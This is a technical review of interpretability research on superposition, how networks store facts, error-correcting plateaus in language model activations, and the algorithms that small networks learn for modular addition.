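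A Bloom filter is a compact way to record which items are in a set. Each item has a few positions in a row of bits, and adding the item switches those positions on. The filter reports an item as present if all of its positions are on. Suppose item A has positions 1 and 4, B has 2 and 5, and C has 1 and 5. Adding A and B switches on positions 1, 2, 4 and 5, so the filter also reports C, which nobody added. A Bloom filter can make this kind of mistake, but it never misses an item that is in the set.

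Gibson's network behaved in much the same way. The input weights fell into two clusters, which gave each token a codeword, and the output weights had exactly the same pattern. Where several active codewords overlapped, their values added up, and the neurons reduced these sums so that all the active positions had about the same value. Occasionally the active codewords together covered another token's codeword, and the network then spread the probability almost evenly over the active tokens and the extra one.

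The loss helps explain why such mistakes are acceptable. When ten tokens are active, giving an eleventh the same probability as the others adds $\ln(11/10)$, or about 0.1, to the loss. Giving one of the ten a probability of only 0.0001 adds about 0.6. Like the fourth power of the error, the KL divergence heavily penalizes ignoring a feature completely.

Gibson also gave a construction that implements a Bloom filter exactly, but the trained network differs from it. The trained network's positive weights vary in size, and its probabilities are more even than the analysis of its codewords predicts. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim note that almost the same things remain unexplained in their own network. Gibson adds that there is no evidence that large language models use Bloom filters.

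### Baselines and the choice of loss

The 0.0833 baseline was correct for the task that Braun and colleagues meant to set, but the network was trained on a slightly different task and beat the baseline by exploiting the difference. A fair baseline has to be able to exploit that difference too. One such baseline would be the best network that keeps only the 50 strongest directions of the target, which comes close to 0.06 without computing 100 separate functions. Bhagat and colleagues checked even more directly, by removing the suspected cause and training again.

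The fourth-power network does much better than the naive solution, but that baseline is too easy, since even random codewords get within a factor of two of the network's loss. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* makes a similar comparison by measuring how many inputs can be active before a linear threshold on the sums entering the neurons can fail to identify one of them. With 50 neurons, the limit is four for trained input weights and three for random ones. With 400 neurons, the limits are ten and eight, and the relative advantage of training shrinks as the networks grow. Training improves the code, but much of the benefit comes from spreading features over many neurons in almost any way.

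It is harder to judge how much a result that depends on the loss implies about ordinary training, partly because a loss can make sharing neurons artificially easy. In a forum discussion of *alternative models of superposition*, a researcher reported that Apollo Research had tried losses that ignore errors on inactive features, and that these always made the task "unrealistically easy". The fourth-power loss does count those errors, but it gives small ones very little weight, with an error of 0.1 counting only a ten-thousandth as much as an error of 1.

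However, language models learn to predict the next token with a loss closely related to Gibson's, so squared error is not the natural standard for them. Their loss heavily penalizes assigning almost no probability to the right token. Gibson's result therefore makes it less likely that codewords appear only under an unusual exponent, though it comes from a different task and a network with a residual connection.

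Neither experiment settles what happens in the middle of a large network, where no loss applies directly to a layer's output. How much an error there matters depends on the later layers. If they apply a threshold, they can remove small errors but not large ones, which should favour sharing for the same reason the fourth power does. If they compute something that depends on accurate values, the trade-off may be closer to the one under squared error. Training a network with several layers of neurons on an ordinary loss, with no penalty on the intermediate results, would test this more directly. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim list deeper networks among their open questions, and ask whether anything like the error correction in the theory would appear in them.

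## Can a hand-written network store as many facts as a trained one?

One way to test an explanation of how a trained network works is to write weights from the explanation alone and see whether they work as well as the trained ones. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did this when they rebuilt their 50-neuron network from a list of codewords and three numbers. In July 2026, two researchers published the same test as a challenge for a harder case, storing arbitrary facts. If a hand-written network stores fewer facts than a trained one of the same size, the explanation is incomplete. Equal performance is weaker evidence that the explanation is right, since two networks can store the same facts in different ways.

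### Memorising random pairs

Each fact in the challenge is a pair of tokens and a label that the network must return. The researchers listed every possible pair, shuffled the list, kept one pair for each fact they wanted, and divided these evenly among the labels. The labels follow no rule, so a network can only memorise them. The task represents lookups such as recalling Michael Jordan's sport, which can't be determined from either name alone.

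The researchers trained one-layer transformers with different parts switched on or off to find out which parts matter for storing facts. They searched for the largest set of facts that each transformer could learn without an error. The MLP (multilayer perceptron), the layer of neurons that follows attention, mattered most. Adding one raised the number of facts by 60% to 373%, depending on the other parts. Attention seemed to do little except bring the two tokens together, and networks that summed one vector per token instead usually learned more facts.

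These figures measure how many facts a network learns in training, which can be fewer than its architecture can hold. One variant learned only 504 facts. A commenter then copied into it the weights of a network that had learned 672 facts without the variant's normalisation steps, and it got all 672 right.

The challenge uses a network with almost everything except the neurons removed. For a first token $a$ and a second token $b$, neuron $j$ and the score of label $\ell$ are

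$$h_j = \text{ReLU}(P_{ja} + Q_{jb}), \qquad s_\ell = \sum_j U_{\ell j} h_j$$

and the network answers with the highest-scoring label. $P$ and $Q$ are the input weights and $U$ the output weights. There are fewer neurons than possible input tokens. Entrants may use any method to choose the weights except gradient descent and other general-purpose optimisers, because the method is supposed to embody an explanation of how the facts get stored.

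### An algorithm based on inactive neurons

The two researchers' own entry works as follows.

1. Assign each label its own set of neurons. Two sets may overlap but may not be identical.
2. For each neuron, list all the facts whose labels include that neuron in their sets. Find the most frequent first tokens in the list and set their weights into the neuron to −1. Do the same for the second tokens.
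3. If neither token of a listed fact has a weight of −1, set both to 0. Set all remaining tokens to +1.
4. Set the output weight from each neuron to the labels that use it to −1, and all other output weights to 0.

After these steps, a neuron's input is never above zero on a fact in its list, because the two weights are either both 0 or include a −1. The correct label always scores exactly 0, and a wrong label scores less than 0 if any of its neurons is active. The researchers used inactivity to mark the correct label because inactive neurons all output exactly 0. Active neurons vary in strength, so if activity marked the correct label, a wrong label with one very active neuron could score higher than the right one.

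Suppose there are three neurons, first tokens A, B and C, second tokens x, y and z, and six facts, each labelled red, green or blue. Red uses neurons 1 and 2, green uses 1 and 3, and blue uses 2 and 3. The list for neuron 1 contains the red and green facts, which are Bz, Cy, Az and Cx. C and z appear most often in it, so they get −1 and the other tokens get +1. The same method gives −1 to B and y for neuron 2, and to A and x for neuron 3.

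| Fact | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Red score | Green score | Blue score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bz → red | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Cy → red | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Az → green | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Cx → green | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Ay → blue | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Bx → blue | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 |

All six answers are right, although every token occurs with two different labels.

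A seventh fact, Ax → red, breaks the scheme. Neurons 1 and 2 now have to be inactive on Ax, so step 3 lowers their weights for A and x to 0. The first six facts still work, but neuron 3 is also inactive on Ax, so all three labels tie at 0. Changing neuron 3's weights can't fix this, because it would have to be active on Ax and Bz but inactive on Az and Bx, and its inputs on Ax and Bz always add up to the same total as its inputs on Az and Bx. Random facts contain many such patterns, so each label needs several neurons that fail on different facts.

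### How far the hand-written weights fall short

The researchers tried many values for the number of neurons per label and for the share of tokens that get −1, and kept the best. When a network had to get only 90% of its facts right, the trained networks stored about 9.7 times as many facts as the hand-written ones. Both kinds stored facts roughly in proportion to their number of weights. When every fact had to be right, the ratio reached about 27 and grew with network size.

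They also tried a hybrid, with hand-written input weights and trained output weights. Trained networks stored only about 3.5 times as many facts as the hybrids, under both accuracy requirements. The hybrids also did much better than networks with random input weights and trained output weights, so the hand-written input weights do help. The fully hand-written network fell further behind the trained one at 100% accuracy, but the hybrid did not, so the widening gap probably comes from the output weights. The remaining factor of 3.5 must come from the input weights.

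An earlier attempt came closer on a simpler task. *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization* (2025) describes networks that memorise a random table of zeros and ones, with one token for the row and another for the column. Here is a construction for a table of nine entries, in which each neuron has a bias of −1 and the output adds the two activations:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\0&1&0\\1&0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&0&0\\1&0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

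The first neuron is active when the row and the column are each 1 or 3, and the second is active when the row is 1 or 2 and the column is 2. Each neuron contributes a simple pattern, and the patterns add up to the table. Trained networks stored about 2 bits per parameter, compared with 1.58 for the best hand-written network. The trained weights were messier because they could take any value and neurons could subtract as well as add. The post does not explain the details of the trained solution.

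### The weights look different

The hand-written network from the 2026 challenge has input weights of only −1, 0 and 1. A network trained on the same number of facts had roughly similar input weights, with a narrow cluster near zero and a broader cluster on either side. In a network trained on as many facts as it could hold, the clusters had mostly merged. The output weights differed more, because the trained ones had large positive values as well as large negative ones.

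The hand-written and trained networks differed most in their neurons. The hand-written network marks a label by which neurons are inactive, while the trained networks seemed to use patterns of active neurons. Better output weights could therefore close the gap in capacity without making the hand-written network an accurate description of how the trained ones store facts.

The researchers also have a far more efficient construction that illustrates this problem. It needs one more neuron than there are input tokens, so it doesn't qualify for the challenge. The first token turns off every neuron except its own and a constant neuron. The second token then sets the activation of the first token's neuron to the number of the correct label. To turn an activation $v$ into an answer, the network can give label $\ell$ the score $2\ell v - \ell^2$, which is highest for the label closest to $v$. If $v$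 is 3, for example, labels 1 to 4 score 5, 8, 9 and 8. With 1,000 tokens, 1,001 neurons store all million possible facts without an error. But this is a lookup table copied into the weights, with two neurons active at a time, and the researchers doubt that training would ever find it.

Shortly after the challenge was published, one of the researchers behind it reported in the comments that AI agents had found hand-written solutions that performed about as well as the trained networks, and sometimes a little better. The researcher was reporting from memory and wanted to check the solutions before posting them. The agents' next task was to find solutions whose weights and activations also look like those of the trained networks. That is a better target than performance alone, because agents that try many constructions and keep whatever scores highest are themselves a kind of optimiser, so a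 high score from them may come with little explanation.

### Facts as associative memories

Theorists have approached the same question with associative memories, which store pairs of vectors in a table of weights. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, give each input $x$ a random vector $e_x$ of length 1 and each answer $y$ a random vector $u_y$. The memory is a sum with one term per fact:

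$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)} e_x^\top$$

Here $f(x)$ is the right answer for $x$. Multiplying $W$ by $e_x$ returns the vector of the right answer plus a small amount of every other answer's vector, because random vectors overlap slightly. The network then picks the answer whose vector matches the result best.

With 1,000 dimensions, $W$ has a million weights. If it stores 10,000 facts with different answers, the right answer scores about 1. A wrong answer's score is the sum of about 10,000 products of two overlaps. Each product is about 0.001 in size and random in sign, so the sum is roughly 0.1 in size. In general, this noise is about $\sqrt{N}/d$ for $N$ facts in $d$ dimensions, so the number of facts can grow almost as fast as $d^2$, the number of weights. If the input vectors had to be exactly perpendicular, there could be only 1,000 of them.

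An MLP can raise the overlaps to a power. Squaring an overlap of 0.03 reduces it to about 0.001, so the other facts interfere less and the memory can store more of them. Nichani and colleagues proved that the number of facts an MLP can store is proportional to its number of parameters, up to logarithmic factors, and found that the capacity of trained memories grows at the predicted rate.

They also showed that attention can store facts without an MLP. "France" adds support for every answer about France and "capital" adds support for every capital, so only Paris gets support from both. Their trained transformers could trade MLP parameters for attention parameters and keep nearly perfect accuracy. The MLP was important in the 2026 challenge, but that task was different. In the attention construction, each relation has its own set of possible answers, so adding separate support from the two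 tokens works. With random labels, as in the challenge, Ax and By may share one label while Ay and Bx share another, and no sum of separate contributions can produce that pattern.

The match in growth rates is weak evidence that trained networks use these memories. Each fact takes a certain number of bits to store, so the parameter count of any efficient method must grow at about the same rate. Comparing the parameter counts themselves distinguishes the methods better. In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) calculate that the original construction's guarantee requires $\log^{11} F$ times as many parameters as the theoretical optimum for $F$ facts. For 10,000 facts, this factor is about 40 billion (using natural logarithms). The original construction did much better than its guarantee in experiments, but still needed 5 to 150 times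 as many parameters as their own construction.

Dugan and colleagues store a short code for each answer instead of its whole vector. They choose half of the first layer's weights at random and solve a system of linear equations for the other half, so that every input produces exactly the right code. A random matrix then expands the code into a vector close enough to the answer. The researchers who set the 2026 challenge tried a version of this method on their own task. In preliminary results, it beat their hand-written network and their hybrid, but not the trained networks. They thought a network was very unlikely to learn this method through training.

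*MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) returns to a sum over facts. It squares the overlaps and adds a step that fits each weight matrix to the data by least squares. Here are the comparisons so far.

| Construction | What trained networks achieve |
|---|---|
| 2026 challenge, all weights hand-written | 9.7 times as many facts |
| 2026 challenge, output weights trained | 3.5 times as many facts |
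| Dugan and colleagues, all weights calculated | The same facts with about 1/20 of the parameters |
| Dugan and colleagues, both stages trained separately | The same facts with about 1/4 of the parameters |
| Garcia and colleagues, weights fitted by least squares | The same facts with 1/6 to 1/10 of the parameters |
| The same, inside a one-layer transformer | The same facts with at least 1/3 of the parameters |

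These results come from different tasks, so the table can't be used to rank the accounts. Most of the smaller gaps come from constructions that leave more of the weights to training or fitting. Those constructions are less informative about the mechanism, because fitting may find structure that nobody has described.

The title *MLPs are Hebbians* refers to a theorem that sounds like a direct answer to the question of mechanism. (A Hebbian memory is a sum over stored pairs like $W$ above.) Write an MLP as $B\phi(z)$, where $\phi(z)$ is the list of activations on input $z$ and $B$ the output weights. Let $\hat\Sigma$ be the average of $\phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^\top$ over the $F$ stored inputs, and assume that it has an inverse. Then

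$$\frac{1}{F}\sum_{i=1}^F B\phi(x_i)\,\phi(x_i)^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1}\phi(z) = B\hat\Sigma\hat\Sigma^{-1}\phi(z) = B\phi(z)$$

The left-hand side is a sum over stored facts, and it equals the MLP exactly. The proof doesn't depend on the weights, so the identity holds for a trained network, a lookup table and an MLP with random weights. It is therefore not evidence that training produced one mechanism instead of another, but it is still useful for designing constructions.

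### Storing facts that a transformer can use

Capacity may also be the wrong thing to match. An MLP on its own receives exactly the input it memorised, but inside a transformer, attention mixes in some of the surrounding text. Garcia and colleagues therefore measure the margin, which is how far the right answer's score exceeds that of the best wrong answer. They put trained MLPs of increasing width into a small transformer that had to find one key token among irrelevant ones. The MLPs stored every fact once all margins were above zero, but the transformer used them reliably only when the margins were larger.

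A hand-written network could therefore store as many facts as a trained one and still fail when its inputs are slightly off. One commenter on the 2026 challenge asked whether the agents' solutions tolerate noise as well as trained networks do.

The constructed MLPs passed a limited version of this test. In a one-layer transformer that had learned facts about books and their authors, Garcia and colleagues replaced the whole MLP with one that stored a revised list. With 10% of the facts changed, the constructed MLPs scored above 0.98 out of 1 for making the edits without disturbing other facts. However, the transformer had learned from the start to work with a frozen MLP of this type. Garcia and colleagues have not yet extended their analysis to language models trained on ordinary text, and Nichani and colleagues leave open to what extent larger models use such memories.

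### Are stored facts computation in superposition?

One researcher has argued that most memorisation in language models is probably computation in superposition. GPT-2 stores too many facts about people called Michael to fit into its vector for "Michael", so it has to retrieve them from context. To name Michael Jordan's sport, it must detect "Michael" AND "Jordan" AND "sport". Since GPT-2 stores more facts than it has MLP neurons, it must compute more ANDs than it has neurons.

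The last step doesn't follow, because a network can return the right answer for every fact without computing a separate AND for each. In the example with three neurons and six facts, Bz and Cy produce identical activations, so no readout from those neurons could distinguish the two pairs. The two-neuron network that recognises athletes' names also doesn't represent which athlete it recognised. The simplest associative memory has no nonlinear neurons, yet it stores more facts than it has dimensions.

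The argument is stronger if it counts possible answers instead of facts. When labels are random, whether "red" is correct depends nonlinearly on the two tokens, and usually only one answer is correct for each pair of tokens. A layer with more answers than neurons would therefore meet the definition of computation in superposition. This doesn't establish how the layer computes the answers, because the definition doesn't require a codeword for each fact or even for each answer.

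## Do large language models show the signs that these theories predict?

There is fairly good evidence that large language models store information in superposition. The most direct evidence that they also compute in superposition comes from an experiment published in June 2026, but its result has several possible explanations.

### More tokens than dimensions

A language model has a vector for each token it can output, and it scores a token by how well that vector matches the final activations. Vocabularies often contain more than 50,000 tokens, while the activations have at most a few thousand dimensions, so the vectors cannot all be perpendicular to each other. A model could still avoid superposition by dropping the rare tokens, as the storage network of Elhage and colleagues dropped its less important features when all features were always active.

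*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) examined four families of language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) and concluded that the models represent the whole vocabulary with overlapping vectors. The average squared overlap fell roughly as $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of dimensions. This test is easy to pass, because random directions have an average squared overlap of exactly $1/m$.

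They also used a version of the 2022 storage network to predict how a model's loss depends on its width $m$. When the network stored all its features with some overlap, the loss fell as $1/m$ for a wide range of feature frequencies. When it stored only the most common features, the rate depended on how quickly the frequencies declined. In language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the part of the loss that depends on width fell as $1/m^{0.91 \pm 0.04}$.

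This is close to the prediction, but wider models are usually deeper too, so Liu and colleagues had to assume that the loss due to limited depth falls at a similar rate. They also cite another theory that predicts $1/m$ for different reasons. Their analysis treats tokens as the features, but the debate about superposition is mostly about concepts, and nobody has a complete list of those.

### Why sparse autoencoders are indirect evidence

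Researchers usually look for concepts with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a learned list. The list can be much longer than the number of dimensions, and many of its directions have recognisable meanings, such as a particular landmark. *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) says that "ample evidence" suggests superposition in neural networks. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) calls the evidence indirect and says it comes mainly from the success of SAEs.

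The evidence from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is indirect because training an SAE produces a long list of directions whether or not the model uses them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which some of the weights were frozen at random values. When the language model ran on the reconstructed activations, the frozen versions did only modestly worse. A version that could adjust its random directions slightly did about as well as a fully trained SAE, and sometimes better. Good scores on such measures are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features.

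An SAE can also fail when superposition is present. In controlled experiments with deliberate superposition, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* found that the SAEs learned substantially wrong directions, although a method that started from good directions could solve the same problem. Unless we know the true features, we can't infer much about superposition from whether an SAE succeeds or fails.

### Clusters and circles

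In real language models, related features cluster together, and the months of the year form a circle in calendar order. Features in these models do not form the regular, spread-out shapes of the 2022 toy model.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson et al., 2026) attributes the difference to correlations between words in real text. Suppose "December" and "Christmas" always appeared together. A network could store both in one dimension with a weight of $1/\sqrt{2}$ each. When it reads back "Christmas", that word contributes ½ and interference from "December" contributes the other ½, which gives the correct total of 1. This also needs smaller weights, since the two squared weights add up to 1 instead of the 2 they would if each word had its own dimension.

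In a test on realistic data, the 2022 network was trained to store which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages from Wikipedia. With 200 dimensions, the words formed clusters by meaning. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but penalising large weights during training restored them. In a smaller experiment with 12 features whose correlations followed a cycle, the network arranged the features in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in opposite pairs, as in the 2022 model.

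These results don't contradict the basic idea that features are stored in overlapping directions, but the regular shapes seem to depend on features being nearly uncorrelated. The circle of months is also a problem for the idea that every feature is a single direction, because a position on a circle takes two dimensions to specify. But the circle is not evidence that a model calculates with dates, because Prieto and colleagues found the same circle by applying a standard statistical method to the word data, without training a network.

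### Plateaus around real activations

One predicted sign of computation in superposition is that later layers cancel small pushes to the activations but not large ones.

In an interim report for Apollo Research, Stefan Heimersheim (2024) looked for this in the smallest version of GPT-2. Heimersheim took the early-layer activations for the last token of a ten-token text, rotated them in a random direction, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. This flat region around a real activation is called an activation plateau. Rotating an artificial vector with the same average and covariance as real activations changed the predictions from the start.

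Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found that these plateaus emerge during training and become sharper as training continues or models get larger. Experiments on GPT-2 Large traced the plateaus to the MLP layers. Holding the MLP outputs fixed made them disappear, but holding the attention outputs fixed made little difference.

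Heimersheim also reported that a push towards another real activation ended the plateau sooner than a random push. This would fit the theory, because such a push should be concentrated on fewer features. But the comparison depends heavily on which random directions serve as the baseline. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) introduced a better baseline, and Heimersheim then added a note to the original report that baseline effects might explain much of the difference.

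### Testing whether single features are special

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim designed a more specific test, which looks for what they call feature-specific error correction. A network that corrects errors in superposition should respond to a push along one feature but suppress a push spread over many, because the second resembles interference. They therefore compared pushes along single candidate features with pushes along mixtures of two.

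Most of their experiments used Gemma-2-9B, a language model with 9 billion parameters. They rotated the activations at layer 2 and measured how far the activations at the second-to-last layer moved, taking the median over 30 short texts. For each direction, they recorded the end of the plateau as the angle at which this movement passed a threshold.

Their main candidates were contrastive directions. To find a direction for gender, for example, they averaged the difference in activations between matched sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then rotated the activations towards mixtures of two such directions and fitted the results with

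$$\left(\frac{x}{x_0}\right)^p + \left(\frac{y}{y_0}\right)^p = 1$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the parts of the push along the two directions when the plateau ends, and $x_0$ and $y_0$ are the push sizes that end it along each direction alone. Push size is the sine of the rotation angle. The exponent $p$ describes how mixtures compare with single directions.

Take the directions for wealth and gender, and choose units so that a push of 1 along either one ends the plateau. An even mixture of length $r$ has a part of $r/\sqrt{2}$ along each direction, so the plateau ends when

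$$2\left(\frac{r}{\sqrt{2}}\right)^p = 1, \qquad \text{or} \qquad r = 2^{1/2 - 1/p}$$

If $p = 2$, then $r = 1$, so the mixture ends the plateau as early as a single direction does, and neither direction is special. As $p$ grows without limit, $r$ approaches 1.41, because the plateau ends only when one of the two parts reaches 1 by itself. For wealth and gender, the fit gave $p = 2.40$, so the mixture had to go about 1.06 times as far as a single direction to end the plateau.

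An exponent of $p = 2$ is a natural dividing line for superposition. The response then depends on a sum of squares, which has at most as many independent sensitive directions as the space has dimensions. If there are many more features than dimensions, the response therefore cannot be more sensitive to all the features than to their mixtures.

The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B. The last column applies the formula for $r$ to each mean exponent.

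| Type of direction | Mean $p$ | 95% confidence interval | Extra push for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 6.2% |
| Most active SAE directions | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 4.3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 3.3% |
| Differences between unrelated texts | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 0.8% |
| Directions of greatest variation (PCA) | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 0.5% |

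MELBO searches for directions with a large effect on later layers, without using labelled examples. The fourth row is the strictest control. Its directions are also averages of differences between real activations, but the paired texts don't differ by any consistent concept. This control addresses the baseline problem that weakened the 2024 result, and its exponent is close to 2.

The result for contrastive directions is the most secure. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also found it in five other model families (Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Aya and Yi) and when they changed the layers, the threshold, the source of the texts and the way they measured the response. The mean exponent was always between 2.24 and 2.63. When they gradually rotated contrastive directions towards random ones, the exponent fell steadily to about 2. They tested SAE directions only in Gemma-2-9B, and the interval for MELBO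 barely excludes 2.

### How strongly the exponent supports the theory

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that computation in superposition requires feature-specific error correction. If they are right, an exponent of 2 for every candidate would have been evidence against the theory, and a higher exponent supports the theory but doesn't prove it.

The effect is small. For contrastive directions, an even mixture had to go only 6% further than a single direction, whereas it would have to go up to 41% further if later layers applied a separate, sharp threshold to each feature. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest that their directions only approximate the model's true features, and they tested this in a toy network that denoises 4 to 16 times as many features as it has neurons. The exponent was between 3 and 3.4 for the true features. It fell to between 2.3 and 2.6, about the same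 as in the language models, for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones.

So the small effect is compatible with stronger error correction, but the toy network cannot show that this is the explanation. Its weights were random apart from two fitted numbers, and its activation function, the cube of a hyperbolic tangent, almost eliminates small inputs. The toy network shows that the test can detect error correction that someone has built in.

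An exponent above 2 does not require superposition either. If two features each have their own neuron, and each neuron squares its input, the output moves by $\sqrt{x^4 + y^4}$. This gives an exponent of 4, although the layer has as many neurons as features. The test compares only two directions at a time, so it cannot by itself show that a model has more special directions than dimensions. It also does not use the weights, so it cannot distinguish the codewords of Adler and Shavit from the random connections of Hänni and colleagues.

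A high exponent alone does not show that a direction is a feature. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions that maximise the exponent, and in preliminary experiments found some with high exponents that did not otherwise behave like features. The exponent may therefore be more useful for checking proposed features than for finding new ones.

### Other explanations of the robustness

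A commenter on the 2024 report argued that any competent model should show plateaus, with or without superposition. Small differences between texts rarely change what should come next, so a good model should give similar outputs for similar activations. Heimersheim replied that some form of error correction still seemed necessary to explain the results. The objection weakens plateaus as evidence for superposition, but it explains the 2026 result less well. A model that only read features off linearly could be more sensitive to some directions than to others, but its exponent would still be 2.

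Another possibility is that models pull activations back towards the kinds that real text produces, without correcting each feature separately. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence for this in versions of Llama, OLMo and Qwen. The researchers moved activations along a circle and measured how quickly the output of later layers changed. Each real activation was in a region of slow change, which they call a basin, and a ridge of fast change usually separated two real activations. Artificial activations with similar statistics generally shared one basin.

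The basins also helped Finlayson and colleagues control a model's output. They pushed Llama's activations on English text in a direction that makes the model continue in Chinese. On texts from outside Wikipedia, the best fixed push produced a Chinese token 74.8% of the time. Adjusting each push so that the activation landed at the lowest point of the next basin raised this to 77.9%. The improvement is modest, but it suggests that the basins affect what the model does.

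Basins and feature-specific correction could both be present, since Finlayson and colleagues found separate basins along the directions for language and for refusing a request. If a model corrects each feature separately, any combination of a few features should have a plateau around it, even one that no text produces, whereas a model that pulls activations towards familiar ones may have no plateau there. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) tested activations assembled from SAE directions and found less pronounced plateaus around them than around real activations. That fits a pull towards familiar activations better, though the SAE directions may have been the wrong features.

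Layers also correct each other more directly. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2025) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to undo part of what the previous layer had just added. The cosine similarity between the two additions averaged about −0.2, where 0 would mean that they were unrelated and −1 that they pointed in opposite directions. Layers further apart did not show this opposition. The pattern was absent early in training and developed gradually.

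To check that one layer was responding to the other, Patrawala and colleagues scaled a layer's addition up or down before the next layer received it. Doubling the addition made the next layer oppose it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer often added something in the same direction as the missing addition. This resembles the self-repair that McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) observed in *The Hydra Effect*, where disabling one attention layer caused another to compensate.

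The correction is selective. The next layer cancelled some of the strongest components of a layer's addition almost completely and amplified others by about half. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer adds several possible features and the next one removes those that don't fit the context. For the token "202" in "1,808,202", a layer might add "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove the wrong ones. They have not tested this idea.

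Such corrections would shrink many small pushes, so they could contribute to plateaus. However, a purely linear correction removes the same fraction of a large push as of a small one, which would produce neither a sharp edge nor an exponent above 2. Patrawala and colleagues found that the correction weakens when a layer's addition is more than doubled, which could help create an edge. But GPT-2 has plateaus and is one of the two families without the correction, so the correction cannot be the only cause of plateaus. The 2026 test of six models did not include GPT-2. Measuring the exponent in GPT-2 would show whether single features can be special in a model without the correction.

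## Do networks trained on modular addition all learn the same algorithm?

Modular addition works like addition on a clock face. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. The general task is to add two whole numbers $a$ and $b$ and give the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus. Small networks can learn to do this perfectly. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about what the networks learn, even though they can run them on every possible input and understand the mathematics of the task completely.

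### The Clock algorithm

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons to add modulo 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers for training. The network soon memorised these, but took about 10,000 passes through the data to learn to add the other pairs correctly. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

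From the weights, Nanda and colleagues read off the following algorithm, which later papers call the Clock.

1. Pick a whole number $k$, the frequency, and let $w = 2\pi k/113$. Place each input $a$ on a circle at the angle $wa$ by storing $\cos wa$ and $\sin wa$.
2. Combine the two inputs into the point at the angle $w(a+b)$, using the identity below and a similar one for the sine.
3. Give each possible answer $c$ the score $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which reaches its maximum of 1 only at the right answer.
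4. Do the same with a few other frequencies and add up the scores.

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$

One frequency would be enough in principle, but the right answer would score barely higher than some wrong ones. The network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With frequency 14 alone, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is just short of the 113 steps in a full turn. If all five frequencies count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the same wrong answer scores about 1.4.

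These frequencies appeared throughout the network. Five cosines of the form in step 3, each with one fitted weight, explained 95% of the variance in its scores. Of the 512 neurons, 433 responded mainly to a single frequency. Nanda and colleagues also broke the scores down into waves and deleted one frequency at a time. Deleting any of the five raised the loss considerably, while deleting any other frequency did not. When they deleted everything except the five, the loss fell by 70%.

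They also found that the neurons affect the scores almost entirely through ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Removing those directions from the neurons' activations raised the loss from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

This is strong evidence that the scores come from waves in $a+b$ at five frequencies, but weaker evidence for step 2, which requires multiplying the two inputs' sines and cosines. Nanda and colleagues found the products in the neurons' activations after the ReLU, and a nonlinear function can create products by itself. For example, $(\cos wa + \cos wb)^2$ contains the term $2\cos wa\cos wb$. Two of the four attention heads also seemed to multiply, but a network could instead add the two points on the circle and do the rest of the computation in its neurons.

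### The Pizza algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found networks that seem to do this. They trained two transformers to add modulo 59. One was a standard transformer. In the other, attention gave both inputs the same fixed weight, so it could not multiply them, and its neurons received only the average of the two points. That average is

$$\tfrac12(\cos wa+\cos wb,\ \sin wa+\sin wb) = \cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

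The bracket on the right is a direction that depends only on the sum, so the averages of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre of the circle. The lines for different sums divide the disc like the cuts in a pizza. The factor in front determines how far each average lies from the centre.

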